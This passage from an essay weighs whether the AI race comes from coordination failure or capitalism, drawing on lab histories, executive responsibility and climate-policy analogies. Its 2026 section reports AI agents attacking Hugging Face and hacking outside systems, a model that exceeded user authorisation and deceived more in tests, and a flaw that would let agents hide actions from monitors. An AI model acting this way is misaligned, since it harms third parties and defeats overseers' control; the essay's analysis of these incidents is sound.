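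DeepSeek began with little need to please outside investors, though it is neither a charity nor a state laboratory. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but American chip restrictions were. He wanted Chinese researchers to make original discoveries instead of following the Americans. National pride, scientific prestige and a belief in AGI explain this ambition better than a desire for quick returns does, and the government's cautious plans do not explain it.

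In January 2025 DeepSeek freely released the weights of R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public one. Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases, so an open developer funded by a hedge fund had sped up a company with many investors. DeepSeek also appears to have put less effort into safeguards. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to persuade to comply with harmful requests than American ones. The center had an interest in the comparison, and its findings don't show that DeepSeek did less on safeguards because it feared rivals.

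### One technology under different economies

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier think such projects prove that the technology does not determine how people develop it. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* (2026), they imagine an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which outcome occurs.

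Sanders and Schneier apply this to whole countries. American companies keep training larger models at enormous cost and put them into every web search, which Sanders and Schneier regard as a business decision, not a technical necessity. Chinese developers, working in a different political and economic system, give away smaller and cheaper models that can run on ordinary equipment. Swiss public institutions made Apertus with licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower.

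The Swiss example supports them best, because the team's sacrifices had no obvious commercial reason. The Chinese example is less clear. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese developers, who would have to economise on computing power under any economic system, and most of the leading developers are companies with investors. Their models are also not always small. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters.

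Sanders and Schneier also have trouble separating technological problems from capitalist ones. They classify flattery as a technological problem, yet blame it on companies training models to please users, which companies have a commercial incentive to do. They count keeping models within their guardrails among the problems that OpenAI and Anthropic have prioritised, though their essay appeared on 11 August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

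They want to steer AI towards the public benefit rather than slow it down, and they think China's open models show that pledges to scale back deployment are futile. This assumes that Chinese developers would continue regardless of what Americans did, which the race models leave open. Public ownership, licensed data and hydropower also would not make a dangerous system safe.

### Did the money or the ambition come first?

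OpenAI's history has two plausible readings. One is that any charity that reaches the frontier needs so much capital that it becomes a company like the others. The other is that OpenAI's founders already wanted to win when they had no investors, and the investment came later.

The dates suggest that ambition came first. Altman proposed building AGI before Google in 2015, and OpenAI's charter said it had to be at the cutting edge a year before it had a company that investors could put money into. Ai2, whose leaders did not insist on being first, has remained a nonprofit since 2014. But ambition doesn't explain why working at the frontier was so expensive. OpenAI had to compete for researchers and computers with Google, which could pay for them out of its profits. Even a charity had to match what a rich company was willing to spend, which is close to what Marx meant by external coercion.

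Raising capital also limited what OpenAI could do later. In 2017 its founders could still have settled for a smaller laboratory, though it would have hurt their pride. By 2023 its employees had shares to sell and its investors had billions at stake, and when the directors fired the chief executive, he was back within a week. Ambition explains better than profit why OpenAI entered the race, but its need for capital helps explain why leaving would now be so hard.

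Any comparison of legal forms also has a selection problem. Suppose 20 groups start nonprofit laboratories, and only four are determined to be first. Those four raise billions and reach the frontier, while the other 16 publish useful research that few people outside the field hear about. Someone who studied only the frontier would see every nonprofit racing, although four-fifths of nonprofits do not. Studying only the other 16 would suggest that nonprofits are careful, but nobody knows what those laboratories would do if they were a month behind a competitor.

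One way around this is to follow a single organisation as its ownership changes. In February 2019, a month before it set up its capped-profit company, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages over the next nine months. In 2025, its Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax safeguards if a competitor did without them. By then OpenAI had taken on investors, but it also faced much stronger competitors, and delaying GPT-2 had not cost it any sales. Altman now thinks the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced, so he may also have become less cautious because the harm he feared never came.

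A public laboratory with as many chips as OpenAI would be a better test, but none exists. A government would probably pay for that many chips only if it wanted to get ahead of a rival.

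## Whether executives are to blame when competition presses on them

The dispute over whether Moloch or capitalism is to blame is separate from the one over whether to blame the system or the people who run it. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx declined to hold the individual capitalist "responsible for relations whose creature he socially remains". He explained capitalists' conduct by their position, without flattering them. People who blame Moloch reach much the same conclusion.

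Many people in both camps blame particular people or companies. Mark Carrigan objected that talk of Moloch could excuse the people involved. In the AI safety community, Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Marxists and rationalists may therefore both blame the system, and people who blame Sam Altman may want quite different reforms.

People who argue about whether an executive is responsible often mean different things by the word. They may mean blame, influence or duty. He deserves blame if he did wrong without a good excuse, he had influence if events would have gone differently had he acted differently, and his duty is what he ought to do next. A driver whose new brakes fail causes a crash without deserving blame, and a passing doctor has a duty to help although she did not cause it. An executive might have little influence over the AI race and still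 deserve blame for hiding its dangers, or deserve no blame for how it began and still have a duty to help end it.

### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

AI companies commonly justify their haste by arguing that no rival would be as responsible with the technology, as Fortune (2026) explained when Coxon resigned. The argument denies that a company's restraint could do any good, and it works only if all of these claims are true:

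- If this company stops, another will certainly build the dangerous system.
- The other company will build it about as soon.
- The other company will be less careful, or will use the system worse.
- By staying in the race, this company reduces the danger more than it adds to it.

In December 2022, a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an influential early reply from within the safety community. Grace (2022) complained that people who feared extinction would spend years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed slowing down AI as too ambitious.

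In one of her simple games, whether a player should build the system depends heavily on whether a rival is certain to build it. A player loses 1 by building, a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, and both players lose 10 in a disaster. If the rival is going to build, a player who holds back loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the disaster. A player who builds too loses 1 for certain and another 10 only if there is a disaster, so building is better unless a disaster is more than 90 per cent likely. But if the rival will hold back, building makes sense only when the risk is below 45 per cent. When the risk is between 45 and 90 per cent, then, the only reason to build is that the rival will.

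Grace doubts that anyone can be so certain, because she thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Countries with very different cultures have also held back human cloning and the genetic modification of babies without explicitly agreeing to. These examples count against the idea that every valuable technology is inevitable. They don't show that one company's withdrawal would stop AI, since laws and public disgust restrained cloning, and no cloning company ever had as much revenue as OpenAI. The claim that a competitor would build the technology anyway is strong for a slightly better chatbot, which several companies could build, but much weaker for a superintelligence, which nobody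 yet knows how to build.

The replacement might also take longer. Scott Alexander guessed that removing any single company would slow progress by less than 10 per cent. If superintelligence were five years away, a 10 per cent delay would be six months. Grace thinks even short delays are valuable, because safety research continues in the meantime and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did in February 2020 when Covid-19 was spreading. Rivals copy the leading company's methods and raise money by promising to catch up with it, so its departure should slow the field more than a straggler's would.

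Several companies claim that their rivals would be worse, but at most one of them can be the most careful. An executive is also a poor judge of whether his rivals would be worse, since believing it flatters him and lets him carry on. Grace suspects that people exaggerate how much the winner's identity matters. If a rival can control its AI, she thinks, its values may not be much worse than one's own, and if nobody can control the AI, it makes little difference who switches it on. She returned to this point in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), arguing that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

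Even a company that really is more careful may not do much good by staying. Suppose five labs are equally fast. The careful one would cause a disaster 10 per cent of the time if it finished first, and each of the others 20 per cent of the time. If the careful lab stays, it wins one race in five, and the overall risk is 18 per cent. If it leaves, the risk is 20 per cent. Its presence saves two percentage points. Leaving would be safer if the extra time brought the other labs' risk below 18 per cent, or if the shock of its departure had more than a one in ten chance of leading governments to stop the rest. (This counts only the danger. Someone who expects great benefits from AI would be slower to welcome a halt.)

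A careful company can defend itself by saying that its rivals can use its safety research. In one of Grace's spreadsheet models, this sharing is a reason not to race. The model assumes that an uncontrolled AI has a 7 per cent chance of destroying everyone and a further 7 per cent chance of locking the world into a mediocre future. The rival spends everything on speed, and half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival. The player's best choice is to put all its effort into safety, which gives up any chance of finishing first but makes the rival's AI half as safe as it could be. Grace admits that such models are probably not very good, but they do show that a person can care who wins, face a reckless opponent and still do better by not racing.

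### Whether the founders made the pressure themselves

English law denies the defence of duress to someone who chose to join a criminal gang and should have foreseen that its members might threaten him into committing crimes. The founders of AI companies face a similar objection when they cite competition as an excuse, because they helped to create that competition. Altman helped to found OpenAI so that Google would not build AGI first, and OpenAI later alarmed Google into hurrying. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company that became its closest competitor.

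An employee who joined last year, or an executive at an older company that the newcomers set out to beat, can fairly say that others created the pressure. Who started the race matters more for blame than for deciding what to do now. If stopping alone would achieve nothing, it would achieve nothing even when the executive who started the race does it. But his part in starting it gives him a stronger duty than a bystander's to help end it, for instance by accepting rules that hurt his company.

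### How much room the companies had in 2026

Liv Boeree said in a TED talk on Moloch that AI needs leaders who are willing to flip Moloch's playbook. An AI alignment researcher replied to her post of the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum that willingness might not help, because such leaders could lose their jobs for trying. He thought it mattered more how much freedom leaders have to act differently and what they lose by doing so. Mark Zuckerberg has a great deal of freedom, since he controls most of the votes at Meta and investors cannot remove him. Sam Altman has less, because OpenAI's directors can dismiss him, although his staff once forced them to take him back. Their companies' actions in 2026 give a rough idea of what they lost by being cautious.

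OpenAI slowed down twice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research computers, then let the work resume in stages. On 7 August it delayed GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had committed to slowing its own model for that reason before. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind for longer, while smaller training runs continued.

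The company spoke of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors, which is a lasting expense. Fortune (2026) reported an outside estimate that investigating the attack took $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI takes in $15 million in about two hours, based on the revenue that Axios reported in September.

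OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the largest run had restarted on 28 August. Customers began to get GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave both models a score of 53 on its Intelligence Index that week, so the pause had not left OpenAI behind.

OpenAI gave up more in the second slowdown. On 20 September a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days. In the same period OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model did not reliably stay within what users had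 authorised or tell them clearly what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor.

Rivals did move ahead this time. By the end of September, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first, with a score of 58, and OpenAI had no new flagship to compete with it. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after the planned release of the model it replaced. OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Anthropic's latest Fable model by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about a twentieth of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the Fable model's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. Even if OpenAI's comparison favors its own model, the company had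 lost a few weeks at the top and was still in the race.

It is harder to say what those weeks achieved. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and that OpenAI extended its monitoring in response. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

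Anthropic also had incidents in which its models hacked outside systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it disclosed that for several weeks it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier environments in which it trains them. It did not say how much this cost. It released Fable 5.1 the day after the announcement, so any delay to its products was probably small. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work that summer without an agreement, which must have made slowing less of a competitive disadvantage for each of them.

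Meta delayed Muse, its personal AI agent, by several months to work on safety. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo necesario"* (2026) translates a post on X in which Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had not asked everyone else to go first. Meta had less to lose by waiting than OpenAI, because it was behind at the time. Its models still caught up in October, as the Fortune journalist Emily Forlini reported in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (2026).

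Zuckerberg concludes from Meta's delay that no common slowdown is necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his argument that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, because customers will reject agents that disobey them and companies will pay heavily for the damage they do. This argument works for faults that customers notice, but much less well for damage to third parties, such as Hugging Face, and a company cannot pay compensation for a catastrophe that destroys it. Forlini concluded from Meta's arrival at the frontier that a coordinated slowdown fails if one party won't comply, and that Zuckerberg is the one likely to refuse.

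None of these companies came near the ruin that threatens Marx's mill owner. Their pauses lasted between 11 days and several months, and the worst commercial result that outsiders can see is a few weeks without the best model. An executive who says that competition left him no time for another month of tests is therefore making a weak excuse. But nobody tried a pause of a year, so there is little evidence about whether a company could survive one. The companies also had selfish reasons to be careful, since another escape could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and regulators, so their pauses do not show whether they would accept a large loss purely for the sake of other people.

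### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed the promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, giving a version of the replaceability argument as its reason. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

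The new condition matches the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. It also makes the promise weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. OpenAI's charter has the opposite gap because its promise to stop applies only when a trusted rival is ahead, so if the two companies are level, neither promise requires anything.

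Anthropic gave up no sales by changing the policy, and it had never announced a pause under the old one, but it lost trust. A rival can rely on a promise to stop regardless of what others do, but has no reason to slow down if the promise lapses when he comes close. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the rule openly instead of keeping one it expected to break, and six months later it paused its risky training environments although no pledge obliged it to. But it did so after its own models had misbehaved, and stopping then is much easier than stopping when a model works well and only the forecasts are frightening.

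### Leaving and staying

Coxon resigned on 8 September after four months at Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left without any Anthropic shares, because employees' shares vest after six months. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which gives him a financial interest in one of the two companies he attacked. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. He doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and thought that preventing one might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

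His most serious charge against individuals was that many executives and senior researchers phrase their views "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprints the post, but outsiders cannot check the private conversations he describes. If he is right, competition is a poor excuse, because executives can tell the public what they tell their colleagues without stopping any training. Doing so might unsettle investors just before a share listing, but voters and legislators cannot weigh a danger that executives play down.

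Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that his colleagues sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, but he has stayed at the company. He said that Anthropic was trying its best and admitted that it had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He put the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent, but Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* explains that he thinks current models pose little risk and fears what might follow if AI systems improved themselves. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that he was appalled that anyone could believe AI might kill everyone and keep working there.

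The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do it more enthusiastically. Anyone who counts only consequences will tell George to take it. Williams objected that this treats George as a mere channel for results, when his own actions matter to him in a different way from other people's.

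Hubinger has a better case for staying than George has for accepting, because Hubinger works on controlling AI and may add something that a replacement would not. Coxon's job gave him less of a defence for staying. Kim describes him as a pretraining researcher, which means he worked on the large first stage of training that gives a model most of its knowledge. If he had stayed, he would have helped make the models more capable.

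One resignation barely slows a company with thousands of staff. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a few days, so he probably influenced the public debate more than the pace of research. Employees have more power as a group. The OpenAI staff who forced the directors to reinstate Altman in 2023 could have used that power to insist on slower training, so staff who say they are powerless are right only about themselves as individuals.

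### Responsibility without guilt

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that when many people produce a harm together, asking who is guilty is often the wrong approach. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy finds a flat she can just afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she does not have. Her family may end up homeless even though the landlords and agents treated her decently and broke no law. Young calls this a structural injustice. She argues that everyone whose ordinary actions help produce it shares a responsibility to change the arrangement, which they can do only by acting together. She asks how much power each person has over the process, how much they gain from it, what interest they have in changing it, and whether they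 belong to a group that could act.

By these standards, researchers, investors and chip suppliers all have duties concerning the AI race, and the heads of the leading companies have the heaviest. None of Sandy's landlords could end homelessness in the city, but a few chief executives could slow frontier AI development considerably. In 2022 Grace guessed that persuading the ten most important lab leaders would be enough for "a decent slow-down", though she admitted she had little evidence for this.

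Young also distrusted blame because it makes people defend themselves instead of changing anything. Some in the AI safety community avoided criticising developers for a similar reason, fearing that friends who were researchers would feel betrayed. Grace rejected this kind of cooperation because she thought it was one-sided. She wrote that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world", so asking them to slow down does not wrong them.

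An owner's duty does not disappear when he cannot act alone. Marx records that in 1863, 26 firms with potteries in Staffordshire, among them Josiah Wedgwood's, petitioned for a law to limit child labour. They deplored the practice but said that no agreement between manufacturers could prevent it. Competition kept each firm from shortening the children's hours by itself, but the firms could still ask Parliament to bind them all. Dario Amodei's proposals for slowing the whole industry are a modern counterpart. A company that says only a common rule would let it slow down, and then pays lobbyists to defeat the rule, cannot use competition as an excuse.

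In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum doubted that duty and blame can stay separate for long. She argued that a person who has a duty to help change an unjust arrangement and does nothing for years becomes guilty of that failure, even if the arrangement was never his fault. On this view, the blame AI executives bear will depend on what they did about the rules that would have let them all slow down.

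## The same dispute over climate change

People who study climate change have argued for decades about whether to blame it on a coordination failure or on capitalism. Governments have tried some of the remedies each side proposes, so there is a track record to judge them by, which the dispute over AI still lacks.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the coordination account of environmental damage its best-known image, an imagined pasture open to all, in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). The herdsmen are in the same position as the fish farmers on Alexander's lake, because each keeps all the proceeds from an extra animal but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else.

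If an extra cow brings its owner $100 and costs each of ten herdsmen $15 in lost grass, he gains $85 by adding it. If all ten add one, each ends up $50 worse off.

Hardin thought pollution was the same problem in reverse, because a factory adds something to the commons instead of taking something out. He argued that private property had solved overgrazing but made pollution harder to stop, since a factory owner on a riverbank tends to think he has a right to muddy the water flowing past his door. Hardin wanted laws and taxes that would make polluting cost more than cleaning up, and called the principle "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The essay is mainly about population growth, but it opens with the nuclear arms race, which two American scientists had described as a dilemma with no technical solution.

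The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real commons and found that many had lasted for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half the money. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers fought over the best spots until they began drawing lots for them each September and moving one spot along each day. If someone took a spot out of turn, the fisher entitled to it that day would confront him.

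The herdsmen in Hardin's example never talk to each other, but Ostrom studied villagers who made rules and checked that their neighbours kept them. She also recorded commons that collapsed, and found that those that survived usually had a clear membership, rules that the users had helped to write, and easy ways to catch cheats. Her evidence shows that people can escape Hardin's tragedy, but it gives less reason to expect that countries will do so with the atmosphere, which has eight billion users and no clear membership.

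### Why mill owners chose steam

Hardin's herdsmen are all alike, with a few cows each, but anti-capitalist writers on climate change start from the fact that a small group of people owned the mills and decided what powered them. The Swedish scholar Andreas Malm traces the problem to the British cotton industry, which moved from water wheels to coal-fired steam engines in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. In *The Origins of Fossil Capital* (2013) and his later book *Fossil Capital*, Malm argues that water was still abundant and consistently cheaper than steam, and so rejects the usual explanation that Britain was running short of other energy.

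In his view, owners chose steam because it gave them more control over workers. The best rivers were often in the countryside, where owners had to attract and house workers and could not easily replace them if they went on strike. A steam engine could stand in Manchester, where thousands of people needed work. Water mill owners had also made up for dry spells by working people longer when the river was high, so laws limiting working hours hurt them more. Cassegard (2016) highlights another of Malm's reasons, that steam let owners avoid the collective rules and coordination that water would have required.

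This last reason complicates Malm's case. Engineers had proposed large reservoirs to keep the rivers running in dry weather, but the mill owners along each river would have had to share the cost and agree on when to release the water. If they passed up cheaper power because they could not cooperate, a coordination failure among capitalists helped create the coal economy.

Whether steam was cheaper also depends on which costs are counted. Suppose a mill would pay £500 a year for water power and £800 for steam, but would also have to spend £400 a year housing its workers if it used the river. Steam is then £100 cheaper overall, and the owner has simply chosen the less expensive method. Malm could accept this and reply that steam was cheaper only because town workers had so little bargaining power. Some on the left are unconvinced for other reasons. *Malm's "Fossil Capital"* (2021), a review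 from the British socialist group Workers' Liberty, describes the book as mostly a stylised narrative with a Marxist gloss, much of it drawn from earlier historians.

The American geographer Matthew Huber focuses more on the present. In *Climate Change as Class War* (2022) he argues that the people who own power stations and factories and decide how to run them are responsible for climate change, and that calculating each consumer's carbon footprint distracts from them. He thinks middle-class environmentalists have alienated workers by telling them to consume less and by supporting carbon taxes that raise their bills. He wants unions, starting with those in the electricity industry, to fight for public investment in clean power that would make energy cheaper.

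*Hobbes's difficult idea*, a post on the Canadian blog In Due Course, makes the opposite complaint about the left. It argues that environmentalists keep looking for an ideology, such as "market fundamentalism", to explain why nobody acts, when a collective action problem would produce the same inaction among people with no ideology.

### Emissions without shareholders

The Soviet Union's emissions are hard to explain for anyone who blames capitalism for climate change, just as its weapons and whaling are for anyone who blames capitalism for races. In 1990 it emitted almost 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, about a sixth of the world total, compared with about 5 billion for the United States. It emitted less per person, at 13 or 14 tonnes against about 20, but its economy was much smaller. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, it emitted roughly twice as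 much as the United States per dollar of output. Russia's emissions then fell by about two-fifths in the 1990s, mainly because its industry collapsed.

These figures show that an economy without private owners can waste energy on an enormous scale. But hardly any government tried to limit carbon dioxide before 1990, so the figures do not show that Soviet planners ignored a warning that capitalists heeded. Malm does not dispute that Stalinist economies had their own ways of growing by burning fossil fuels. He replies that those economies no longer exist, and that the emissions people now have to stop come from a capitalist world.

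But state ownership of energy continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Saudi Aramco, which the Saudi state almost entirely owns, produces more oil than any private company. Norway taxes carbon heavily at home and still exports oil and gas through a majority state-owned company. Hafner-Burton and Mildenberger point out in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* that interests that benefit from carbon can capture policy in autocracies as well as democracies. A government that relies on oil revenue has much the same reason as a shareholder to want drilling to continue, so the divide may be between those whose income depends on fossil fuels and everyone else, whoever legally owns the wells.

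### Did countries really free-ride?

Legal Planet's *Our Mental Models of Climate Change* (2015) notes that scholars have asked since the 1980s whether cutting emissions is a prisoner's dilemma or a milder game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by free-riding, which means benefiting from other countries' efforts without making the same effort itself. In the milder game, a country can benefit from cooperating if enough others do. Most of these scholars assumed that distrust between countries was the central problem.

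Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged that assumption in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They reasoned that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would base their climate policies on what other countries did, and would do little until a treaty stopped others from free-riding. They found instead that governments had adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, with or without such a treaty.

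Some countries have acted on climate change without waiting for others to join them. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Sweden and Norway followed in 1991, before countries had agreed on the United Nations climate convention. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it for the United States, which produced more than a third of the emissions it was meant to cover. The European Union and Japan ratified it anyway, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005. When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, no other country left with it.

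Aklin and Mildenberger instead explain climate policy as the result of distributive conflict within each country. A carbon tax hurts coal companies, their workers and the towns that depend on them, and helps makers of wind turbines. A country's policy depends on which side has more power. Australia began charging for carbon in 2012, and a new government abolished the charge two years later, although no foreign country had done anything to provoke the change. American climate policy has reversed with almost every change of president since 2001.

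Some countries did complain about free-riders. When Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, its environment minister objected that the treaty did not bind the United States or China. But Canada also had a growing oil industry and a government sympathetic to it, so the complaint may have been an excuse. Aldal's *Exploring the problem structure of policy making* examined the public statements of five countries that strengthened their Paris pledges in 2022 and found both kinds of reasoning. Governments talked more about collective action to international audiences than at home, and the two democracies talked more about domestic winners and losers than the autocracies did.

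In their 2023 paper *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg objected that standard models of collective action predict neither reciprocity nor inaction without a treaty. If they are right, Aklin and Mildenberger tested predictions that the theory does not make.

A small example shows why. Suppose ten identical countries can cut emissions, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. The first unit costs the country cutting it 0.5, and each further unit costs 1 more than the last. Acting alone, a country will cut one unit, because the second would cost it 1.5 and bring it only 1. If all ten acted for their common benefit, each would cut ten units and gain 50 instead of 9.5. Without a treaty, all ten free-ride, yet each still makes some cuts. If one country stops cutting, the other nine still do best by cutting one unit each. The model therefore predicts Europe's decision to carry on without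 the United States, as long as Europe's cuts were modest.

Aklin and Mildenberger stood by their view in their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Kennard and Schnakenberg's criticism weakens the original tests, but it also makes the free-rider theory harder to test. If modest action and no action are both consistent with free-riding, the theory's defenders need to identify evidence that would count against it.

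Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, had already proposed an answer. A country that cares only about its own people counts only the climate damage within its borders. A large country suffers more of the damage from its own emissions, so it would set a higher carbon price. In their model the price is proportional to population, which means the United States would charge about 2.6 times as much as Japan and 33 times as much as Sweden. The actual average price per tonne of emissions in 2020 was $0.73 in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden.

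Across 195 countries, Schmidt and colleagues found no sign that larger countries set higher carbon prices. The result was the same when they left out China and India, looked only at Europe, or allowed for income and other differences among the 40 countries that had a price. However, a carbon price is only one kind of climate policy, and the United States has relied more on subsidies and regulations. The data also don't fit governments that care about the whole world, because in the model all such governments would set the same price. Domestic politics more plausibly explains such large differences in price, and Schmidt and colleagues cite a survey in which climate experts named opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle to policy.

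This evidence counts against the simple free-rider model, but coordination can still matter. A steel company may lobby against a carbon price because its foreign competitors pay none. The domestic conflict then arises partly from the lack of agreement between countries, and a tax on imports could weaken the company's opposition.

### What each diagnosis led to

People who blamed free-riding wanted treaties with binding targets and a price on carbon. The countries with Kyoto targets met them as a group, though much of the reduction came from the industrial collapse in eastern Europe. The world's fossil emissions still rose from about 24 billion tonnes in 1997 to more than 37 billion in 2024, mostly because of growth in countries without targets. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*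 estimates that the rest of the world has pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for every tonne pledged by the United States. This is evidence against the idea that other countries are leaving the cuts to America. However, the estimate covers pledges rather than actual cuts, and it does not show whether other countries pledged more because America did.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a tougher remedy in 2015. Countries in his climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a small tariff on all imports from countries outside it. In his model, voluntary agreements achieved little, but tariffs of a few per cent were enough to persuade most countries to join at a modest carbon price. Nobody has built such a club. The climate club that the G7 countries started in 2022 has no tariffs. Since January 2026 importers of steel, cement and some other goods into the EU have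 owed a charge for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them, but it applies only to those goods and doesn't penalise countries for staying outside a club.

Carbon pricing has cut emissions where it lasted. By 2024 emissions from the power stations and factories in the EU's carbon market were about half their 2005 level, though renewable energy subsidies also helped. But voters can see the cost of a carbon price more easily than its benefits. France suspended a planned rise in fuel tax after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018, and Canada scrapped its carbon charge on household fuel in 2025. Voters and opposition parties at home brought about these defeats, as we would expect from Aklin and Mildenberger's account.

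Those who blame domestic conflict or capitalism want to weaken the fossil fuel industry and build up its opponents. *Global Climate Policy beyond the Paris Agreement* argues that the UN's rules pay too little attention to obstruction. Campaigners have pressed universities and pension funds to sell their oil shares, and governments have subsidised clean industries that will then lobby for more climate policy. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, with some $370 billion for energy and climate, was the largest American attempt. Republicans in Congress cut back much of it in 2025, although many of its projects were in their districts. The new factories had not created enough political support to protect the law.

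China has invested far more and kept investing. In 2024 it installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity, but it also began building more coal power than in any year since 2015. Its public investment has added clean energy without forcing coal companies, most of them state-owned, to cut back.

The most successful climate policy, Germany's support for solar power, fits neither diagnosis neatly. From 2000 Germany paid generous prices for solar power, and manufacturers, many of them Chinese, expanded to meet the demand. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, so even countries that cared little about the climate had a reason to buy them. Germany paid for a benefit that went largely to other people, which a free-rider would not do. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, challenges the view of climate policy as a tragedy of the commons and emphasises that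 early action can make it easier for others to act later. Global emissions grew by roughly 2 per cent a year in the decade to 2013 and by well under 1 per cent a year in the next, but they have not yet begun a sustained fall.

### What carries over to AI

None of these scholars was writing about AI, so any lesson for the AI race is an extrapolation. The easiest lesson to apply is Kennard and Schnakenberg's point that free-riders still make some effort. A company can find a short pause to be in its own interest and still do much less than everyone would want, so the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 do not refute the coordination account.

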